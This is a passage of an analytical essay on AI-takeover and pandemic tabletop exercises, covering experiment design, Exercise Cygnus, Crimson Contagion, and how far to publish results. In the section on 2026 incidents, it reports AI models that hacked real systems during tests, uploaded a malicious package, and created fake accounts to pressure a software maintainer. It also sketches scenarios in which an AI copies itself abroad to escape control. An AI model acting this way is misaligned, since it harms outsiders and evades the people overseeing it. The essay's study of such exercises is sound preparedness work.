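Using 7.84 gives the researchers an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. With these shares, they need 36 groups for each version, or 72 in all. If the shares were 60 and 50 percent, they would need about 385 for each version. With a dozen people per group, even the smaller experiment would take 864 players, while RAND's ten runs of Viral Uplift used 119. Teams of four would reduce that to 288 players, which is feasible, since Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts for their comparison of people and language models.

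The experimenters should assign groups to the two versions at random and have every facilitator run both equally often. A facilitator who makes shutdowns look frightening will then do so in both versions, so the difference between the versions can still be measured. The experimenters should also publish their materials. *Rocky Mountain Navy's Wargame SITREP 230322 N5/N7 Plans/Design (2023)* quotes the researchers Goldblum and Reddie, who released their game manual and an account of their design decisions so that others could replicate the study or change the design.

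Such an experiment would show that a close competitor makes players hesitate, but not that half of all real Presidents would refuse to act, because the 50 percent depends on the briefing, the options and the players. Murphy warns against forgetting that people made the model and then studying it instead of the world. Experiments are also a poor way to find surprises, because researchers have to know in advance which factor to vary. An open-ended exercise is better for that, and researchers can then test its most interesting decision in an experiment.

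### Overriding an unwelcome result

A sound result does not help an organisation that rejects it. Green describes how executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played the managers of competing generators in a new market. The behaviour in the exercise was so far from what they expected that they ignored it. The company suffered for this, and a manager later said that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

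Organisers can also change the game. The best-known case is Millennium Challenge 2002, a large US military exercise in which Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing force, Red, and sank a carrier battle group. Halldale's *Gaming the Wargames* reports that the organisers restored the ships and their dead sailors to play. They then forbade Red to fire on incoming aircraft and paratroopers, moved its air defences into the open where the US side, Blue, could easily destroy them, and removed chemical weapons from what had been a free-play scenario. Van Riper quit within a week and wrote a 21-page critique. An official report a decade later acknowledged "significant limitations".

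Refloating the fleet had some justification. Congress had required the exercise to include a forced landing with live fire, and the troops could not practise one with the fleet sunk. An exercise can reasonably restart after an early disaster so that everyone gets some training. But only the part before the restart, which Blue lost, could test whether Blue's methods would work against an enemy who was free to respond.

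The same temptation will arise in exercises about AI. Suppose a company invites 15 executives to spend a day testing its emergency plan, and the person playing the AI has copied itself to a foreign data centre by half past nine. The facilitator will want to rule that the copy failed, if only so that the exercise can continue. That is fine if the report gives the first result as prominently as the later ones, states who ordered the restart and lists every new limit on the AI player. If the report says only that the team contained the AI by mid-afternoon, someone can compare it with the definition of failure the organisers wrote beforehand.

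### The scenarios and the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several AI models broke into real systems during tests, which provides a partial check on the scenarios' assumptions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases involving Claude models. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta confirmed a similar break-in, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and Google also confirmed one.

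In a separate case, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that in a July test Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

Robot Insurgency got some important things right. Its designers reasoned in 2025 that a rogue AI would act, at least at first, through computer networks. They set the first turn in late 2025 or early 2026, only months before the real incidents. The players also asked for a way to tell whether an AI's cyberattack was deliberate or accidental. That turned out to be hard, because neither word quite fits Anthropic's cases, in which the models attacked on purpose but in what their instructions called a simulation.

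The cause of the real cases was more ordinary than the one in the scenario. The scenario's agents belong to nobody and have unknown motives, whereas the real models were doing the jobs their testers had given them. They failed because they gave too little weight to evidence that the victim was real. Exercises in which a player runs a misaligned AI, such as Adler's, lead people to look for an AI that protects itself and hides its intentions from its developers. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. The British case did involve deception, but the target was an outsider who stood in the way of the task.

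The incidents were also much smaller than the scenario's attack, and different people had to deal with them. Robot Insurgency brings together a President's senior advisers after 26 deaths. In 2026 the first people to deal with the incidents were testers, the companies whose systems the models entered, and the maintainer of a software project. RAND's exercise includes none of them. An official who learned from the exercise to watch for hijacked trucks might not recognise a strange package in a software repository as a related problem.

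The investigators still had the model and could test it again, which RAND's players could not do. When the UK institute replayed its scenario, it told the model that the target was a real and unrelated person, and the rate of attack did not fall. Repeating a test with one fact changed produces much better evidence about an AI's behaviour than having people play the AI, however many take part.

It is easy to be too generous in these comparisons, because a detailed scenario will match something in the following year's news, and plenty of people expected AI agents to break into computers. The incidents do not confirm the later parts of Robot Insurgency, in which the agents spread around the world and take over factories. For a fairer comparison, designers would need to publish a few specific predictions with each scenario, such as how the first serious incident will start, who will discover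 it and whether the AI will try to hide. They could start the next round of exercises with a test that has accidentally reached a real company, with one player as the tester and another as the company.

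## What past exercises changed when published, leaked or kept secret

An exercise's findings, however well supported, can change something only if they reach someone who can act on them. Nobody can check whether findings from AI takeover exercises led to better preparation, because the crises in those exercises have not happened. Covid-19 makes that check possible for pandemic exercises. In the years before it, Britain and the United States each ran a large influenza exercise and restricted the report. Both reports reached the public only after the pandemic had begun, and official documents now show who knew about the findings and what those people did.

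### Exercise Cygnus

Public Health England, then the government's public health agency, ran Exercise Cygnus from 18 to 20 October 2016. It was much bigger than a tabletop exercise, with more than 950 participants, from ministers to prison staff, mostly working from their usual offices by phone and email. The exercise centred on four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee. In the scenario, Britain was in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic and had not yet received a vaccine. The pandemic could affect half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths.

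The exercise report, which the government later released as Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and listed 22 lessons. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff who remembered the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, but local officials doubted that social care could support them.

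Kevin Dodds, a health security official, told ministers in *Future handling of the report into Exercise Cygnus* (2020) that every participant had received the full report with its annexes. Local partners had received only the 14-page main part, retitled "Summary Version", through a government portal. They did not receive the annex containing the detailed commentary on each lesson.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, *Module 1* (2024), describes large gaps in this distribution. Only eight of 42 local resilience forums, in which emergency services, councils and other bodies plan together, had taken part in the exercise. The Local Government Association obtained the exercise report only in 2020, through another body's legal action. Private care home providers could not learn from it either, although the hospitals' plan depended on social care.

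The people with the most power did know about the exercise. In February 2017 the Prime Minister, Theresa May, chaired a subcommittee of the National Security Council that ordered a programme of work in response. But according to the minutes, nobody mentioned the main conclusion, that the country could not cope. The subcommittee agreed to consider three useful steps: asking non-essential workers to stay at home, planning for pandemics with different characteristics, and taking more radical measures to stop a virus spreading. Two months later, the new Pandemic Flu Readiness Board left all three out of its work plan.

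The subcommittee never met again. The board was supposed to finish by early 2018, but it held no meetings between November 2018 and November 2019, while the government reassigned staff to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry concluded that the board would have missed its deadline anyway. In June 2020, work on 14 of the 22 lessons was still incomplete.

Officials drafted an influenza bill because of Cygnus, and it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020, according to a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2020). This was probably one of the easier lessons to act on, because a small group of officials could write a bill without buying equipment or hiring care workers.

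### The leak and the release

In spring 2020, journalists, members of Parliament and the public asked for the report, and the government refused. A group of doctors began legal action. *The Sun* printed findings from a leaked copy on 28 April, and *The Guardian* put the whole report online on 7 May. A week later, Dodds advised ministers to release it. Officials had withheld it partly to protect candid discussion and partly to avoid alarming people during the pandemic. But government lawyers now thought there was a 50 to 70 percent chance that a tribunal would overrule the refusal.

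The government published the Cygnus report in October 2020, five months after *The Guardian* did. Leigh Day's *Response To Announcement Of Publication Of Cygnus Report* (2020) quotes two campaigners (an NHS doctor and a journalist) who complained that this was the same document that had already been leaked and that it did not contain the full findings.

The leak therefore made the report public, but too late to affect preparation for Covid-19. It also left unclear how much officials had done. Dodds told ministers in May that there were "no major gaps" in carrying out the lessons, about a month before the progress table showed 14 incomplete. When the government released the report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Annex A* (2020) stated that it had accepted all 22 recommendations and taken action on each. These statements can be consistent, since a department can start work on a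 lesson without finishing it. An outsider would need a list of tasks, owners and deadlines to judge the government's performance.

### Whether secrecy caused the delay

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry blamed the delay mainly on bureaucracy, the loss of institutional memory and competing demands for staff. It also said that wider publication might have prompted criticism, but it rightly called the lack of openness only "a possible cause".

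Scotland did better with the same report. Eight of the report's 22 recommendations were incomplete there when Covid-19 arrived, compared with 14 in the UK table a few months later. The two governments may have judged completion differently, and some tasks were not the same. But secrecy cannot easily explain the gap, because the restrictions on the report applied in both places.

Cygnus was also too narrow. It covered only influenza and began after the virus had spread, so players had no chance to stop it. Before 2020 no British exercise had tested mass contact tracing or a lockdown. Even if officials had acted on all 22 lessons, they would still have had to build those systems from scratch. Publication could have helped only if an outside reader had noticed what the exercise left out.

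The best evidence that secrecy did harm comes from another 2016 exercise, Alice, which dealt with dangerous emerging infections. Local government had no part in it, and the Local Government Association did not learn about it until autumn 2022. Mark Lloyd, the association's chief executive, told the inquiry that knowing about issues such as the potential importance of quarantine "would have changed what we were doing in our local planning". Lloyd was speaking with hindsight and had an interest in showing that the association was not at fault, but he did specify who lacked information, what they lacked and what they would have done differently.

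The inquiry recommended that governments publish a report within three months of every civil emergency exercise and an action plan within six, unless national security prevents it. Pegasus, a newer exercise, involved all four nations of the UK and thousands of participants. In January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the draft pandemic strategy already included interim findings from the first three phases (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The minister said a final phase on recovery would follow in the summer and a report in the winter. On that timetable, the public will have waited more than a year after the early phases to read their findings in full.

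The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* also shows how outside pressure can help bring about change. It replaces the 2011 influenza strategy, which the Cygnus report had suggested reviewing in 2017. The government promised the replacement in its response to the inquiry, which had set a six-month deadline for responding. The inquiry was not the only cause, because Covid-19 itself had made the old strategy indefensible. But ministers find it harder to ignore a public body that keeps asking for progress than a report they discuss once.

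### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises called Crimson Contagion through much of 2019. Two tabletop exercises and a seminar preceded a four-day national exercise in August, which involved 12 states, 87 hospitals and the White House National Security Council. In the scenario, international tourists spread a new strain of bird flu from China, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. The existence of the series was not secret, and slides that the City of Chicago (2019) prepared for its Board of Health in September list all the events.

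HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) identifies problems that became familiar within weeks, as COVID-19 spread. HHS was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. It would need more than $10 billion immediately to secure vaccines and other supplies. The country could not make enough masks, needles or medicines, and imports would not fill the gap because other countries would want them too. States did not know how to request supplies or why the federal government turned some requests down.

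The report's handling instructions limited it to people with a need to know and required them to keep unattended copies locked up. But somebody requested it under the Freedom of Information Act in May 2020, and HHS released all 73 pages unredacted that September. At least by then, HHS evidently saw nothing in it that needed to stay secret.

Congress had heard part of the findings before the pandemic. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who directed the exercise, told a House subcommittee on 4 December 2019 that the country lacked the capacity to make masks, vaccines and syringes. But *Flu Season* (Kadlec, 2019), his written testimony, described the funding problem only as a likely need for "additional funding". The $10 billion figure was in the restricted report, which HHS dated January 2020. Congress controls the money, so the figure would probably have been more useful to it than the general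 warning. Even so, the figure seems unlikely to have secured $10 billion in the few weeks that remained.

HuffPost, summarising a *New York Times* report on a draft of the findings, wrote that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. This criticism is fair but incomplete, because the pandemic began less than five months after the August exercise, which was too little time to build a domestic mask industry. Cygnus is a better test of whether officials act on an exercise's findings, because they had more than three years before the pandemic.

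The exercise prompted at least one quick response. In the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Interview of Dr. Robert Kadlec* (2022), Kadlec says the exercise had shown how poorly his office worked with FEMA, the federal disaster agency, so he sent a deputy, Edward Gabriel, to work there. But this fix depended on one person, and Gabriel fell ill and died around the start of the pandemic.

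Kadlec also describes an exercise whose preparations proved useful before it was held. His office had spent about a year and a half working with Japan on how to fly infected Americans home if there was an outbreak at the Tokyo Olympics. They planned to practise in March 2020 by flying 40 actors from Osaka to Hawaii. Instead, they used the preparations to bring back 321 passengers from the Diamond Princess, a cruise ship with a coronavirus outbreak. There was no after-action report to publish or withhold, and the benefit came from the working relationships and arrangements the two countries had made while preparing.

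American planners, like the British, made the mistake of preparing for influenza. Their plan assumed that the country would have diagnostic tests, a stockpile of antiviral drugs and at least some candidate vaccines. Kadlec says it had none of these for the coronavirus. The planners also did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms, and almost half of the infections on the Diamond Princess were symptomless. Circulating the findings more widely would have corrected these assumptions only if a reader had challenged the choice of disease.

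### A public exercise and a secret one

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security held Event 201 in public in New York in October 2019, with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. Its scenario was a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus. When a new coronavirus did appear within months, conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the outbreak or known about it in advance. In January 2020 the centre had to explain that its exercise had not been a prediction.

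The public exercise led to accusations of planning a pandemic, and organisers of an AI takeover exercise could face similar accusations after an AI disaster. Secrecy attracts suspicion too. The restricted exercise, Cygnus, led to accusations of hiding a warning about a pandemic, and Dodds warned ministers that popular comments on social media treated its unpublished report as part of a pattern of government concealment.

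Proud Prophet, the 1983 nuclear wargame that Rautenbach credits with helping to change US policy, seems to have had influence despite being kept secret. If so, it worked by changing the minds of its participants, without needing a wider audience. Historians would need policy papers from before and after the game to confirm this, along with some evidence that officials changed their position because of it. US nuclear policy could have changed in the 1980s for many other reasons.

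Taking part is evidently not enough to make leaders act on an exercise's findings. British ministers took part in the simulated COBR meetings in Cygnus but did not finish acting on most of the lessons. This may be because leaders can change a war plan by deciding to, while fixing social care takes money and years of work by thousands of organisations. An AI exercise may produce both kinds of finding. A government can quickly decide who has the authority to order a shutdown, but it needs much longer to build a team that can examine a dangerous model.

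| Exercise | Did people able to act know the findings? | Did they act? | Did outside pressure matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus | Ministers did, but many local bodies and care homes did not | Partly, with 14 of 22 lessons incomplete after more than three years | It led to publication, but only after the pandemic had begun |
| Crimson Contagion | Health officials did, and Congress heard an outline | A little, in less than five months | It came too late to affect preparation |
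| Event 201 | Anyone interested could find out | Unclear | Much of the attention came from conspiracy theorists |
| Proud Prophet | The participants did | Reportedly, by changing nuclear policy | Probably not, because the game was secret |

These four cases cannot establish whether publishing findings makes governments act on them, because none allows a comparison between a published finding and the same finding kept secret. The cases are also famous for what happened afterwards. If officials read a restricted report and quietly fixed every problem in it, there would be no scandal, no leak and probably no inquiry, so such successes are easy to miss. Three of the four cases are also less independent than they look, because they came before the same pandemic.

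A better study would compare many exercises, including those that no crisis followed. Suppose publication raised the share of completed lessons from 36 to 64 percent, the same gap as between the UK and Scottish figures for Cygnus. Researchers would need about 49 lessons in each group, by the standard formula for comparing two shares, if every lesson were independent. But lessons from one exercise tend to succeed or fail together. With 22 lessons per exercise and an assumed correlation of 0.2, each group would need 5.2 times as many (1 + 21 × 0.2), or about 254 lessons from roughly a dozen exercises. The inquiry's experts examined material from 12 British health exercises held between 2007 and 2018, so a study of this size is feasible, particularly if the government creates the single online archive that the inquiry recommended.

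### What taking part does to people

Proud Prophet's reputation rests on the idea that playing changes people in a way that reading does not. The designers of Intelligence Rising could test this for AI. According to CSER, players complete surveys before and after the game, and facilitators add their own observations and assessments. CSER's description includes no survey results and no mention of a follow-up months later. The remaining evidence is testimony such as Adler's, which is sincere but comes from someone who already worked on AI safety and chose to write about the experience.

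Cygnus allows a small, unplanned comparison between a minister who was in office for an exercise and one who was briefed on it later. Jeremy Hunt was Health Secretary during the exercise, and the Health Secretary chaired one of the simulated COBR meetings. Matt Hancock took over in July 2018 and learned about Cygnus from officials. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that hearing about the exercise and the board set up to deal with it had been "reassuring", because a structure existed to put things right. A minister who had struggled through the scenario might have been less reassured. However, the comparison does not show that taking part makes ministers more likely to act, because Hunt was still in office for much of the period when the follow-up work fell behind.

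An organisation also loses any effect of an exercise on its players when they leave. Britain changed both its Prime Minister and its Health Secretary between Cygnus in October 2016 and January 2020. If a fifth of officials change jobs each year, only about half of those who played would still have been in the same posts when Covid-19 arrived. The Cygnus report noted that organisations were already losing their memory of the 2009 pandemic seven years later. People are unlikely to remember an exercise of a few hours for longer than they remember a pandemic, so organisers who want a lasting effect on a government probably need to repeat the exercise for new staff.

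To measure how long the effect lasts, organisers would have to survey players again after six months or a year. They would also need a comparison group, because opinions about AI change with the news. Suppose players put the chance of an AI takeover at 20 percent before the game, 35 percent straight afterwards and 25 percent a year later, while people still on the waiting list move from 20 to 24 percent over the same year. The players' estimate would have risen by five percentage points and the waiting list's by four, so the lasting effect of the game would be one point, compared with the 15-point rise measured straight after it.

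Organisers could also measure whether an exercise changed what officials did, separately from whether it changed their opinions. A year later, they could ask officials whether they had written a plan, moved staff or contacted a counterpart in another department because of the game, and check the answers against records. Kadlec's decision to send a deputy to FEMA would count as an effect on this measure, even if his opinion about the likelihood of a pandemic had not changed.

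## Who should see the results

An organiser who wants people to act on an exercise has to decide who should see the results. The history of pandemic exercises does not settle whether publishing findings leads to better preparation, so the organiser has to rely largely on arguments, none of which is strong enough to justify publishing everything or nothing.

### Reasons to keep results among a few people

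People speak less freely when they expect the public to read what they say. An official might admit in a closed room that their department could not find an escaped AI's copies within a week, but would probably not want the remark attributed to them in a report. Companies also hesitate to share information. Lucas's *Thoughts*, a participant's notes on a US government exercise about AI security, suggests that organisations may have enough channels for sharing information but see more risk than benefit in using them.

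An organiser can answer this by publishing what players concluded without saying who said it. Smith and colleagues thank their players without naming them and describe them only by category. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, did much the same after five exercises in 2024 about an authoritarian candidate winning the presidency. Its 175 participants included former governors, former cabinet members and retired generals, according to the centre's description, quoted in the forum post *It is time to start war gaming for AGI*. Categories offer less protection in a small group. One run of Robot Insurgency had a single government principal, so a remark credited to "a principal in the first run" would identify the speaker to anyone who had seen the guest list.

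Some results could also help an attacker. A good exercise can accidentally produce an information hazard, which is true information whose spread can cause harm. If a cloud engineer and a power grid specialist work out where an escaped AI would hide, their notes could also help one hide. Companies train AI models on text from the internet, so a published plan could end up in the training data of later systems. Even a restricted audience may draw the wrong lesson. A commenter on the same forum post was reluctant to take exercises to the military in case officers became "excited by capabilities".

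Most findings are too general to be dangerous, though. Smith and colleagues published the players' view that the US government was poor at shutting down compromised robots and control systems. They also reported that players wanted ways to deter hostile states from exploiting the crisis. A hostile government could have guessed both points and would not learn from them which machine to attack. A legislator or a robot manufacturer can still act on them.

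An invented example shows why the level of detail in published results matters. Suppose a weakness has a 40 percent chance of being fixed if the organiser stays silent, and an unfixed weakness has a 1 percent chance of leading to an attack. The overall risk of an attack is 0.6 × 1 percent, or 0.6 percent. If a general warning raises the chance of a fix to 60 percent, the risk falls to 0.4 percent. But if the organiser also publishes instructions that triple the chance of an attack on an unfixed system, the risk rises to 1.2 percent, even though a fix is more likely than if the organiser had stayed silent.

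Organisers have published general findings even from exercises on biology, where the details can be especially dangerous. Shenk and colleagues did so for RAND's exercises on an AI-generated virus. Severance, O'Prey and colleagues (2025) published findings and recommendations from an exercise on AI and biology for NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

Publishing games could also encourage the race they are meant to warn about. If every account shows the United States and China racing, officials in both countries may conclude that the other side will never stop. The concern is serious because the rules of some games make racing the default. But a secret exercise leaves the same impression on its players, who may be the people deciding whether to race. Publishing the rules at least lets readers see how much of the race came from the game's design. Organizers can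 also use a public report to argue against racing, as Severance and colleagues do in a foreword that warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety and security.

Readers may also mistake fiction for a forecast, as happened with Event 201. Organisers try to prevent this with disclaimers. The Brennan Center stated that it was not predicting who would win the election, and Girven says much the same about RAND's exercises. But people who retell the story often leave the disclaimers out. Secrecy does not solve the problem, because a leaked exercise reaches the public without its explanations. After news broke in October 2026 that AI companies were rehearsing for a political backlash, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) described the exercises as "Pentagon-style war games", and readers had no published scenario to compare with that description.

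The most practical argument for restriction is that attention is scarce. If a dozen officials could settle who may order a shutdown, an organiser might achieve more with 12 one-hour briefings than with 10,000 downloads. Curi reports that the AI companies' planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, which appears to be a similar choice. But an organiser first has to work out who the right dozen people are, and has to start again when they change jobs. A public version also takes little extra work once the organiser has written a good briefing.

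### Reasons to publish

Publication lets people outside the project find its mistakes. Smith and colleagues thank two peer reviewers who also work at RAND. Such reviewers can catch many errors but may share the organisation's assumptions. A power engineer elsewhere might read that players wanted to take infrastructure offline before an attacker reached it, and point out how long a power grid takes to restart. Organisers could instead show a draft to a few outsiders who promise to keep it confidential. This would catch some mistakes, but they would have to guess which kinds of expert they needed.

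The public also has a stake in the decisions and votes for some of the people who make them. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise disagreed about how much safety to give up for a lead over China. Intelligence officials know more than voters about China's AI programme, but they have no special authority on how much risk the country should accept. The public may also have a part in the response. Players in Robot Insurgency discussed whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, which could not work if civilians had never heard of the plan. These are reasons to publish the choices and their downsides, though they don't justify giving every voter a list of vulnerable power stations.

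Organisers often cannot tell in advance who will be able to act. RAND sought a wide range of players because of uncertainty about AGI, and the same reasoning applies to readers. In 2026 one of the people who had to deal with an AI's attack was the maintainer of a software project, whom few organisers would have listed among important officials. That maintainer would probably not have read a RAND report. Publication works better when the organiser also writes to the groups most likely to need a finding, such as software maintainers, and asks them to pass it on.

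Private exercises can also serve the people who pay for them. Curi reports that AI company executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that US leaders will turn to after a first catastrophe. If companies have spent months rehearsing for that moment and legislators have not, the companies will arrive with proposals while Congress is still working out what happened. Those proposals might be good, since the companies understand the technology, but nobody outside the companies would know which alternatives they had rejected.

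Publishing the results does not remove a funder's influence, but readers can look for signs of bias if they know who paid. RAND names the donors behind Robot Insurgency and states that they have no influence over its findings. Companies need some privacy to test their own weaknesses. If they had to publish every embarrassing result, they might run easier exercises or none at all. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to publish the findings that affect other people's safety and keep the details of their defences private.

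### How organisers release results now

RAND comes closest to publishing routinely. It commits to publishing its research findings openly, and Smith and colleagues include members of the public among their intended readers. RAND released the report by Predd and colleagues on Two Moonshots on 14 October 2025 and the one on Robot Insurgency eight days later. It published the report on Viral Uplift in April 2026 and the one on economic disruption that November.

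These four reports cover 46 games, less than a quarter of the hundreds that RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page mentions, so readers cannot tell whether the published games were typical. Some of the others may have been for teaching, and writing a report on each would be a poor use of time. But RAND could list every session with its date, scenario and types of player without revealing anything anyone said.

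In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the AI Futures Project says it hopes millions of people will eventually play through the arrival of superhuman AI and better understand the risks. At 14 people per session, reaching a million players would take more than 71,000 sessions. The group therefore suggests an online version of its game in which language models play the other characters, so that nobody has to facilitate. It expects the online version to look and feel very different from the original but convey similar content.

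An online game would let the public experience the results instead of reading about them. Players could, for example, try pausing AI development and see why it failed. But they would be testing the designers' assumptions about AI, perhaps without noticing, and no facilitator would correct any misunderstandings afterwards. The game would also have the problems that language models cause as players and referees.

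One person who replied to the post urged the group to design for several players from the start, in any mixture of humans and models. That would keep some of the human interaction that seems to make role-play informative. Another argued that a game for millions needs music because it has to engage people's emotions immediately. Music would probably help attract players, but it could also make a fictional takeover more convincing than the evidence justifies. A short debrief at the end could show players which events followed from their decisions and which were fixed in advance.

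Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that the makers of Intelligence Rising, who have run it both as a board game and online, consider the board game's results more instructive. CSER lists five versions of the game for different audiences, including an educational board game and an online role-play. This is a sensible alternative to using one game for everybody. A version for the general public could teach the basic choices, while one for officials could cover their legal powers.

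Government agencies tend to share results within a chosen group. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held a four-hour exercise about a cyberattack on an AI system. More than 50 experts attended, including staff from Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. A CISA official told Axios that the exercise had helped the agency learn whom to contact in the private sector, and had helped companies learn whom to contact in government. These contacts are most useful to the people who made them, so CISA could get much of the benefit without publishing anything.

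CISA ran the exercise under an amber label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that cybersecurity teams use to show how widely a recipient may share a document.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber | People in the recipients' organisations, and those organisations' clients, who need to know it; a stricter version excludes clients |
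| Green | The recipients' wider professional community, but not the general public |
| Clear | Anyone |

The labels depend on trust and do not replace a government's rules on classified information. Their main advantage is that one exercise can use several of them. CISA did not at first disclose what incident the players had faced, which Axios described as standard practice, but it has since posted scenario documents from its exercises. Anyone may share the one from 2024, so another organisation can run the same scenario without learning what any company said about its weaknesses.

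Even an amber label may allow too much sharing for some discussions. Lucas points out that a group of industry partners can include one another's customers, competitors and suppliers. A cloud company could then pass information to a client that competes with the company whose weakness the group discussed. Lucas suggests much more detailed rules for sharing information and for removing sensitive details first.

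AI companies' own exercises are the least visible. Curi's October 2026 report describes executives planning for an event that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and quickly try to shut down AI, but would struggle because so much of the economy depends on it. They noted that many AI models are already free to download. Specialists outside the companies could usefully challenge these assumptions, especially about how Congress would behave.

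OpenAI has replied that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable. That is a fair answer to anyone who takes the exercises as predictions, but it leaves open who outside the company will learn of a danger that an exercise reveals. OpenAI could answer that question without describing any scenarios by publishing a rule for when it shares findings with governments, competitors or the public.

### Telling the government first

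In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the names of the affected algorithms and the exact dates of discovery.

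The public part was still useful because any organisation can protect itself by switching to the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, without knowing what is wrong with the old methods. The weaknesses do not affect these standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and rely on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish switching in several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

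Withholding the rest had drawbacks. On 2 December a notice from the National Security Agency (NSA) alone had called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. A statement from three federal bodies, including the NSA, found no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two descriptions, though they may be compatible, because a threat can be significant without being immediate. The companies also say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but outsiders cannot check this without the dates.

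The Rupture Brief complains that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming confined to two AI companies and the officials they consult. The worry is reasonable, but publishing the methods immediately would have helped attackers before most organisations could replace the vulnerable cryptography. The companies' own argument suggests that secrecy will protect people only for a while. They acknowledge that laboratories outside America are also doing research, and they agree with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

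The result of a tabletop exercise usually depends on the players, the briefing and the referee. A claim that officials would hesitate to shut down an AI, for example, needs criticism from people with different experience, and keeping it secret prevents much of that criticism. A mathematical weakness is easier to assess in private, because it exists whether or not anyone agrees about it and a few specialists can check it.

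The companies could also recommend switching to the new cryptographic standards without revealing how to break the old ones. But if an exercise shows that two ministries each expect the other to order a shutdown, nobody can fix the problem without describing it. An enemy might exploit the confusion, but the description does not give an attacker anything like a method for breaking encryption.

Telling the government first makes less sense when the finding is about the government, because officials could use the time to hide the problem instead of correcting it. An organiser can still give officials a few weeks' notice, provided the officials cannot extend the delay indefinitely. If an exercise reveals a technical weakness by accident, the organiser should treat it like the cryptographic ones, telling whoever can fix it and keeping the details private until it is fixed.

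### Dividing up an invented exercise

Most arguments for restricting the results concern names and technical details, while the arguments for publishing them mainly concern rules, assumptions and decisions. An organiser can therefore release different parts of an exercise to different people. The example below, an exercise called Night Ferry, is invented.

A university institute runs Night Ferry for four hours with 12 players, and a charitable foundation pays for it. An AI agent has escaped from its developer and copied itself onto computers at a cloud company. The players represent two ministries, the developer, the cloud company, an electricity grid operator, a hospital group and the press. One player is the AI. The session produces four findings:

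1. Each ministry thought the other had the power to order the cloud company to shut the machines down.
2. Nobody was responsible for warning hospitals before a shutdown.
3. Officials kept the escape secret for two days, and the press found out anyway.
4. The grid operator's main and backup control rooms use the same login service, so one break-in could disable both.

The grid operator's player mentioned the login service in passing while explaining why a shutdown would be safe. This was a fact about a real company and had nothing to do with the fictional AI. Accidents like this are the reason to agree on how to handle results before anyone starts talking. The institute had told the players in the invitation who would see their remarks. Its written agreement with the foundation allowed the foundation to correct factual errors but not to delay or block publication.

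After the session, two people separately sort the notes. For each item, they ask whether someone could use it to cause harm and whether the people who need the finding would still understand it without the dangerous detail. Someone from outside the institute settles any disagreement.

| Part | What it contains in Night Ferry | Who sees it | When the institute reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The briefings and the AI's secret goal | The public, but only after the last planned run | After the third run, in four months |
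| Rules | The allowed moves, the odds and the referee's reasons | The public, on the same day as the scenario | After the third run |
| Who said what | The recording and full notes | Two analysts, with each player able to check their own remarks | At six months, when the analysts delete the recording |
| Decision points | Findings 1 to 3 | The people who can act on them, then the public | After four weeks |
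| Exploitable detail | Finding 4 | The grid operator, the login supplier and the energy regulator | After 90 days |

The institute is delaying publication of the scenario because it wants to run Night Ferry twice more, and players who had read it would know the AI's goal. It is also holding back the rules because some of them would give away the plot. It can publish the findings earlier, with a short description of the crisis. If it had no more runs planned, it could publish the scenario and rules immediately.

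The two people score the exploitable detail from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity of misuse. They give the login problem a 2 for likelihood and a 5 for severity, because misuse could cause a national power cut. They restrict anything that scores 5 for severity, whatever its likelihood, because multiplying the two scores would give the login problem a moderate 10 out of 25 and understate the risk. Finding 1 scores 2 for both, so they restrict it only for the four weeks that officials have to respond.

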